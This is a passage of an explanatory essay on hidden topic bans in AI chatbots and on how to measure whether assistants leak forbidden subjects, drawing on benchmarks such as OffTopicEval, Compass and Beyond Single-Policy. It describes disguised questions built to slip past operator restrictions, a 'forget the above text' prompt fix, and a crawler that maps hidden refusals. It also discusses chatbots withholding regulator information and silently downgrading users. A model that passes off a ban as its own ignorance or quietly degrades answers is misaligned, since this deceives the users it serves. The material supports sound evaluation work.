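The hidden text was still there on October 15 and gone by October 18, the day before Redact published. WhatsApp told *WIRED* that the instructions were for the chatbot that answers messages to WhatsApp Support, and that they had appeared in the pages because of a bug, since fixed. A spokesperson said the company wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". Redact had an interest in the story because it sells a product to people who want their data deleted, but the Internet Archive's copies of the deletion page also show the instructions on October 9 and not on October 18, and WhatsApp acknowledged that they were its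 own.

WhatsApp's explanation fits part of the second block, because a support chatbot could easily be wrong about the company's liability and a user might rely on its answer. But Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, points out that telling someone which authority handles complaints isn't legal advice. The order on the deletion page, which applied to people who had lost a phone, didn't depend on a legal question either.

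### Fable 5's silent downgrade

Anthropic disclosed a hidden restriction on purpose, but in a place where few users would look. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, that it would downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development without telling users. A researcher using Fable 5 to build an AI model, for example, might get an answer from a less capable model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that AI researchers and other users objected as soon as they found the passage.

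The day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its terms of service and national security. The terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems, and the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. The change satisfied critics of the secrecy but not critics of the restriction, such as Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that everyone except the leading lab should be free to use the top model for frontier AI work.

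A silent downgrade is harder to detect than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. It also hides the filter's mistakes. A programmer whose harmless request set off the filter would have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task, and would have had no reason to complain or to try another company's model. Anthropic said the restriction did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work, but users had no way to check whether their work was affected.

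Hiding a filter makes it harder to evade, because a notice on every blocked request shows people exactly where the filter acts. This protection matters more for a filter meant to stop determined adversaries than for a retailer's election ban. Anthropic evidently decided that the benefit did not justify misleading its customers about which model they were using.

### What users should be told

Operators have legitimate reasons for keeping bans confidential. An employee whose company is being sued would also say that she can't comment, and nobody would expect her to share the lawyers' advice. The reason for a ban can be as sensitive as the subject, and a system prompt may contain work that competitors would like to copy. Explaining a ban can also reveal what it was meant to hide, as the reply about the bunk bed lawsuit did.

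These reasons justify withholding the wording of a rule and the motive for it. They don't justify a false excuse. Here are four ways the assistant could respond if a customer asks whether the retailer is being sued:

| Reply | What the customer learns |
|---|---|
| "I can only help with orders, products and returns." | She has to ask elsewhere |
| "I can't discuss legal matters here." | The same, and that legal matters are off limits |
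| "My instructions tell me not to discuss the lawsuit." | There is a lawsuit, and a rule about it |
| "I don't have any information about that." | Something false, if the ban in the prompt mentions the lawsuit |

The first two keep the secret without lying, while the last keeps it by misrepresenting the company's decision as the chatbot's ignorance. Meta AI and Gemini came close to this in 2024 when they refused to answer questions about the Butler shooting and elections.

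Anthropic's constitution sets roughly the same limit. Under it, a legitimate business reason can outweigh Claude's default of volunteering relevant information, but Claude should not lie and must still tell users what it can't help with. An operator could therefore tell Claude not to discuss regulators, but if a locked-out user asked about them, Claude should at least tell her that she needs to ask someone else. The users WhatsApp's order would have affected most, those who didn't know that regulators handle such complaints, would benefit least from this protection because they wouldn't know to ask.

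OpenAI's Model Spec also lets operators narrow the subjects an assistant covers. Since September 2025, however, its top level, Root, has contained rules that OpenAI says nobody can override in any conversation. In the same revision, OpenAI clarified how models should treat confidential system and developer messages, and introduced a style of refusal it expected to be more transparent. In the August 2026 revision, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

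In the October 2025 text, OpenAI also said that, for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, people should be able to see the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them. It promised additional transparency when it changes that behaviour significantly, for example through system messages or because of local laws, and especially where the change could affect fundamental human rights. An unannounced ban on ChatGPT mentioning privacy regulators would be hard to reconcile with these commitments. They don't cover a retailer that pays to use the model, so its customers may never learn about the retailer's rules.

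Both documents also mainly describe how a model should behave, but an operator can restrict a chatbot in other ways, such as with a filter. Claude could not have told Fable 5's users about the downgrade if a filter had already sent their request to another model. Whoever runs the filter has to notify users, as Anthropic began to do in June.

Cornelißen recommends replacing the ban with a fixed answer approved by lawyers when users have a legal right to the information, such as how to have their data deleted or where to complain. This resembles the factual notice that Meta could have given its chatbot about the Butler shooting. WhatsApp already had suitable text in its privacy policy. Cornelißen also advises companies to leave out of a chatbot's instructions anything that would embarrass them on a front page. A retailer that followed this advice might remove any mention of the lawsuit from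 its prompt and have the assistant send all legal questions to a named office.

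## How leaks are measured

A tester could check whether WhatsApp's support chatbot follows its instructions by sending messages on the forbidden subjects and reading the replies. The result can vary severalfold depending on which messages the tester sends and what they count as a leak.

### Building a test

The first step is to write the rule in enough detail to settle awkward cases. From "Do not discuss the election" alone, a tester can't tell whether the assistant may mention that the shop closes early on Election Day. The retailer should decide this before it sees any replies, or it will be tempted to excuse leaks.

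The tester then needs three groups of messages:

| Group | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| On the subject | "Who is ahead in the governor's race?" | Declines and offers help with an order |
| Borderline | "Will Tuesday's rally delay my sofa, and who is speaking at it?" | Gives the delivery date and leaves out the speakers |
| Off the subject | "Which of these two sofas gets your vote?" | Compares the sofas |

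AI models can write most of the test messages. For *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations, including a car maker whose assistant must not discuss competitors or lawsuits. A model wrote ten plausible requests for each rule, models then produced harder variants, and automatic checks removed messages that didn't fit, leaving 5,920. People who reviewed the harder messages agreed with the automatic labels about 90% of the time. If one in ten of those labels is open to dispute, a difference of a few percentage points between two chatbots on the harder messages means little.

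The tester should send each message several times, because replies vary. Some messages should come late in a conversation, since NPR's reporters got their lists of candidates only after a first refusal. An operator with customers in several languages should repeat the test in each. The tester should use the same product that customers use, with its filters and search on, and then repeat the test without the ban to show how much difference the ban makes.

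### OffTopicEval

Since an assistant that refuses everything never leaks, Lei and colleagues built *OffTopicEval* around a score that such an assistant would fail.

System prompts turned each model into 21 assistants, such as one for basic banking questions and one for booking medical appointments. Each assistant received 50 questions it should answer, in English, Chinese and Hindi. It also received 3,351 off-topic questions in each language, taken from a public collection of exam questions on subjects from astronomy to international law.

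Another model then rewrote each off-topic question to look like part of the assistant's job. For example, a question about fractions became a request to classify a transaction. These disguised questions are deliberate attacks, so the plain ones are a better guide to what ordinary customers would experience.

If A is the share of proper questions that the assistant accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions, then

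score = 2 × A × R / (A + R).

The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for proper questions and R, the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99.52% of proper questions but refused only 25.47% of plain off-topic questions and 1.62% of disguised ones. R is therefore 13.55%, and the score is 23.84%.

These are results in English:

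| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
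| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |

An assistant can't win by refusing everything, but the score can still mislead. Mistral scores higher than Qwen3 235B because it refuses more disguised questions, but it also refuses more than a quarter of legitimate customers. Without the disguised questions, Qwen would score 99% and Mistral 84%. Qwen is clearly the better choice for a furniture retailer. Claude 3.5 Haiku received a middling score even though it answered 92% of plain off-topic questions.

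Lei and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 sizes with and without reasoning. Reasoning made five of them worse at refusing off-topic questions and two better. At 32B, the score fell from 72% to 34%. At 30B, it rose from 65% to 89%, the highest of any open model in the study, and at 4B it rose from 51% to 79%. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models worse at refusing these questions, but given the mixed results, an operator can't assume an effect in either direction without testing its own model.

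Results in one language also did not reliably predict results in another. Gemma 3 27B refused 94% of plain off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese and 63% in Hindi.

Testers should continue after a leak because one leak can lead to more. In a two-turn test, researchers sent a human resources assistant a disguised question that its model had previously answered, then an off-topic question. Llama 3.3 70B had refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions in this role, but only 53% after the leak. Mistral still refused 99%, so one leak doesn't always lead to more.

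### Two fixes in the prompt

Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two instructions to the model after the customer's message. The Q-ground instruction is to reduce the message to its simplest question before deciding whether to answer. The P-ground instruction is to forget the text above and concentrate on the system prompt.

| Model | Score without a fix | With Q-ground | With P-ground | Proper questions accepted, before and after P-ground |
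|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.9% | 77.3% | 95.0% | 99.6%, 98.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 65.1% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 84.6%, 86.2% |
| Phi-4 15B | 70.3% | 88.6% | 86.8% | 95.1%, 84.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.0% | 84.6% | 88.7% | 73.1%, 79.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.8% | 57.5% | 51.2% | 73.7%, 37.1% |

P-ground raised Llama's score by 41 points with almost no effect on legitimate users. It caused severe over-blocking in Gemma, and Mistral improved in English but accepted only 19% of proper questions in Hindi with P-ground. Among the closed models tested, GPT-5 gained about three points from either fix, while P-ground made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of proper questions, up from 3%.

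Both instructions also required the model to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No" to show whether it would answer. Some of the gain may come from making the model decide before it writes, and the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of the wording about the system prompt. "Forget the above text" could also cause problems in a real conversation, where a question may depend on earlier messages.

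### Why a deny-list is a different test

*OffTopicEval* mostly tests allow-lists. Its system prompts name some forbidden subjects, but a banking assistant should refuse an anatomy question because anatomy is unrelated to banking. The model only has to detect that the question is far outside its assigned role.

With a deny-list, the forbidden question may be close to the assistant's job. A car maker's customer who asks how a model compares with a rival's is asking a car assistant about cars. *Compass* includes many questions of this kind, and models did far worse on them. The figures are average shares of requests that each model handled correctly:

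| Model | Plain permitted | Permitted but resembling a banned request | Plain banned | Disguised banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 96.6% | 13.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 92.8% | 22.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 92.4% | 26.9% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.6% | 79.7% | 37.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.3% | 82.6% | 39.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-5 refused 98% of plain off-topic questions in *OffTopicEval* but handled only 13% of plain banned requests correctly in Choi and colleagues' test. Banned requests are closer to the assistant's job, which probably explains part of the gap, but the tests also differ in other ways. Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and counted a reply to a banned request as correct only if it explicitly refused. The remaining 87% is therefore not a leak rate, since an assistant that answered the comparison question by describing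 only its own company's car could fail without mentioning the rival.

In another test, each assistant had a small filter model in front of it. With the filter, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly handled 97% of plain banned requests, up from 22%, but only 37% of permitted requests that resembled banned ones, down from 93%. An operator who tested only obvious requests would have missed that drop.

A high score on *OffTopicEval* doesn't show that an operator's deny-list works. To test that, the operator needs questions from its own business that touch the banned subject, such as questions about bunk bed safety for a retailer being sued over bunk beds.

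### Models of 2026

The best evidence on newer models comes from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*. They invented 30 companies with 882 rules and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. A typical request called for a partial answer, such as product information without personal medical advice. A reply failed if it included something forbidden or left out something required.

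Each rule was also tested separately on five of the models. Error rates were 2% to 4% on single rules and 16% to 49% on combined requests. The number of rules doesn't explain this jump, since three rules with independent error rates of 4% would produce errors in about 12% of replies.

Selected results from the nine models tested on combined requests:

| Model | Errors on all combined requests | Errors when the model had to answer one part and leave out another |
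|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.9% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.3% | 46.4% |

The last column is closest to a topic ban because it covers cases like the customer who asks about both a late sofa and the rally. Its errors include needless silence as well as leaks, so these figures aren't leak rates either. The nine models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, which may do better.

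The error rates on single rules are much lower than in *Compass*, but the difference must come largely from the questions and the scoring rather than from progress in the models, because DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, also made errors on no more than about 4% of the single-rule tests. A model can pass a test of each rule separately and still fail when a customer's message involves two, and that finding is more useful to a retailer.

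### Finding bans nobody has announced

These tests all start from a known rule, but *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* starts with only a model and tries to list the subjects the model refuses. This could help an operator find out which bans came with a model it rents.

The method works like a web crawler, which follows links from one page to the next. The program gets the model to list sensitive topics, removes duplicates, and has the model write six requests about each new topic. If the model refuses at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them, the program adds the topic to its list and uses it to find others. The list omits topics that the model refuses less often, such as a third of the time.

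The researchers first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published the 36 topics it was trained to refuse. According to the paper's summary, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, though the paper's results by category add up to 30. Asking the model what it wouldn't discuss revealed 28 and took fewer prompts.

The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained to reason. It found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and the Chinese political system, while direct questioning missed the politically sensitive topics. Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censorship in smaller models trained on R1's output, a family that includes DeepSeek-R1-70B. The two results are hard to compare because the crawler is designed to search for refusals and also counts refusals to write a question.

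In a balanced set of 300 replies from R1, 96% of the refusals had an empty reasoning trace, but only 60% of the replies with an empty trace were refusals. The others included short, harmless answers, so an empty trace suggests a ban but doesn't prove there is one.

The crawler also found that Perplexity's R1-1776 started refusing topics again after quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the uncompressed version refused none of them. Perplexity fixed the problem in its public API by April 8, 2025. A ban's effect can likewise change when a vendor compresses or replaces a model, so an operator should repeat its test after each change.

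The crawler can't distinguish refusals the developer intended from those the model learned by accident. It also needs control over the start of the model's reply, which most commercial services don't offer.

### When the judge is wrong

A program could check whether replies follow the formatting rules in *Control Illusion*, but determining whether a reply discusses the election requires reading it. Large tests usually use another language model, called a judge, to do this.

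Searching for refusal phrases won't work, because a reply can refuse and then give the forbidden content anyway. In *Compass*, such replies made up 61% to 65% of closed models' failures on disguised requests. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) puts mixed replies in a separate category, partial refusal. Its judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority of three AI judges on 97% of one model's replies but only 86% of another's, so a judge that works well on one chatbot may need to be checked again on the next.

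Judges also misclassify compliant and violating replies at different rates. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted rule violations in 318 simulated customer service conversations. GPT-5 correctly classified about 92% of the assistant's compliant turns but caught only 78% to 84% of the violations. GPT-4o caught about half. The violations were unusually hard to spot because the researchers had looked for ones that an AI judge missed. Many of GPT-5's mistakes came from choosing the wrong rule from a long document, a problem that matters less when the judge has only one ban to check.

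Liu and colleagues improved their judge by giving it instructions on what each reply should include and avoid. With the company's full list of rules, Gemini 3 Flash caught 26% of the errors that people had found. With specific instructions for each request, it caught 70% and wrongly flagged four of 85 good replies (4.7%).

They call their error rates conservative because the judge misses so many errors. That is right for their test, but the same judge would exaggerate a rare problem. If r is the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, as for a filter, then

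observed leak rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

With r at 69.6% and f at 4.7%:

| True leak rate | Rate the judge would report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3% |
| 13% | 13% |
| 50% | 37% |

At a true rate of 1%, almost nine in ten of the flagged replies would be fine. The formula can also be turned around to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (r − f).

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, adjusts its results for the judge's measured error rates and widens its margins of error to reflect uncertainty in those measurements. This uncertainty matters most when leaks are rare. If the judge's false-alarm rate is estimated from only four false alarms, the true rate could easily be 2% or 10%, and at either rate false alarms would outnumber real leaks if only 1% of replies leaked. A retailer with a few hundred test replies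 should have people read them all rather than rely on the judge.

### How many messages are enough

Suppose the retailer sends 300 messages about the election and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance that n replies are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a leak rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make a clean result even less likely, so by the usual 5% standard the test rules out leak rates above about 1%.

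If n tests produce no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 replies without a leak. If it finds three leaks in 300 replies, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version of a ban lowers the leak rate from 2% to 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 messages for each version. Sending ten questions 230 times each wouldn't be enough, because the result would mostly reflect how the chatbot handles those ten questions.

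A low rate per message can still mean frequent leaks per conversation. If each reply to an on-topic message has a 1% chance of leaking, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak in 20 such messages is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

Leaks probably cluster within conversations rather than occurring independently, as Llama's behaviour after a first leak in *OffTopicEval* suggests. At the same overall leak rate, clustering would mean that fewer conversations contain a leak, but those that do contain more of them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable habits such as flattery, offers similar evidence. Grok 4.7 failed at least one check on 32% of opening messages and in 39% of longer conversations. If failures were independent, even two messages with a 32% chance each would have produced a failure in 54% of conversations. The 32% and 39% figures come from different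 sets of conversations, so this is only suggestive. An operator should report both the share of messages and the share of conversations with a leak.

### Test questions and real customers

A test's leak rate depends on its mix of questions. Suppose the assistant leaks on 1% of direct questions about the election and 20% of borderline ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a leak rate of 10.5%. If only 5% of customers' election messages are borderline, the rate in real use would be just under 2%. The retailer can correct for this by reporting a leak rate for each group and weighting the rates by each group's share of customers' election messages.

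Liu and colleagues showed that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Two chatbots failed 4% of the tests that a model wrote from the companies' rules without further guidance, and 32% of those written with the full method, which aims each question at a likely mistake. The harder questions are better for finding weaknesses, but they don't measure how often customers encounter them. The same caution applies to a trial on the public chatbots of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, where the researchers judged 44 of 90 replies wrong.

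Among 1,000 real exchanges that people had labelled, 48% involved more than one rule, and errors were about three times as frequent in those as in the rest. A test made up entirely of single-rule questions would therefore miss many of the errors.

Developers' published results have a similar limit. OpenAI (2026) notes in its GPT-5.5 system card that, unless stated otherwise, the results describe offline evaluations, run outside live use. Even a perfect result wouldn't show how the model behaves with a retailer's product pages, search results or customers.

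Checking real conversations, with suitable privacy protections, would help, but on-topic messages may be scarce. If 2% of the retailer's messages concern the election, finding 300 of them by random sampling means reading about 15,000. Using the election filter to find them would save time but bias the result, because the sample would leave out every election message the filter missed. The retailer can search with a different tool, then read a random sample of the remaining messages to check for election messages that both tools missed.
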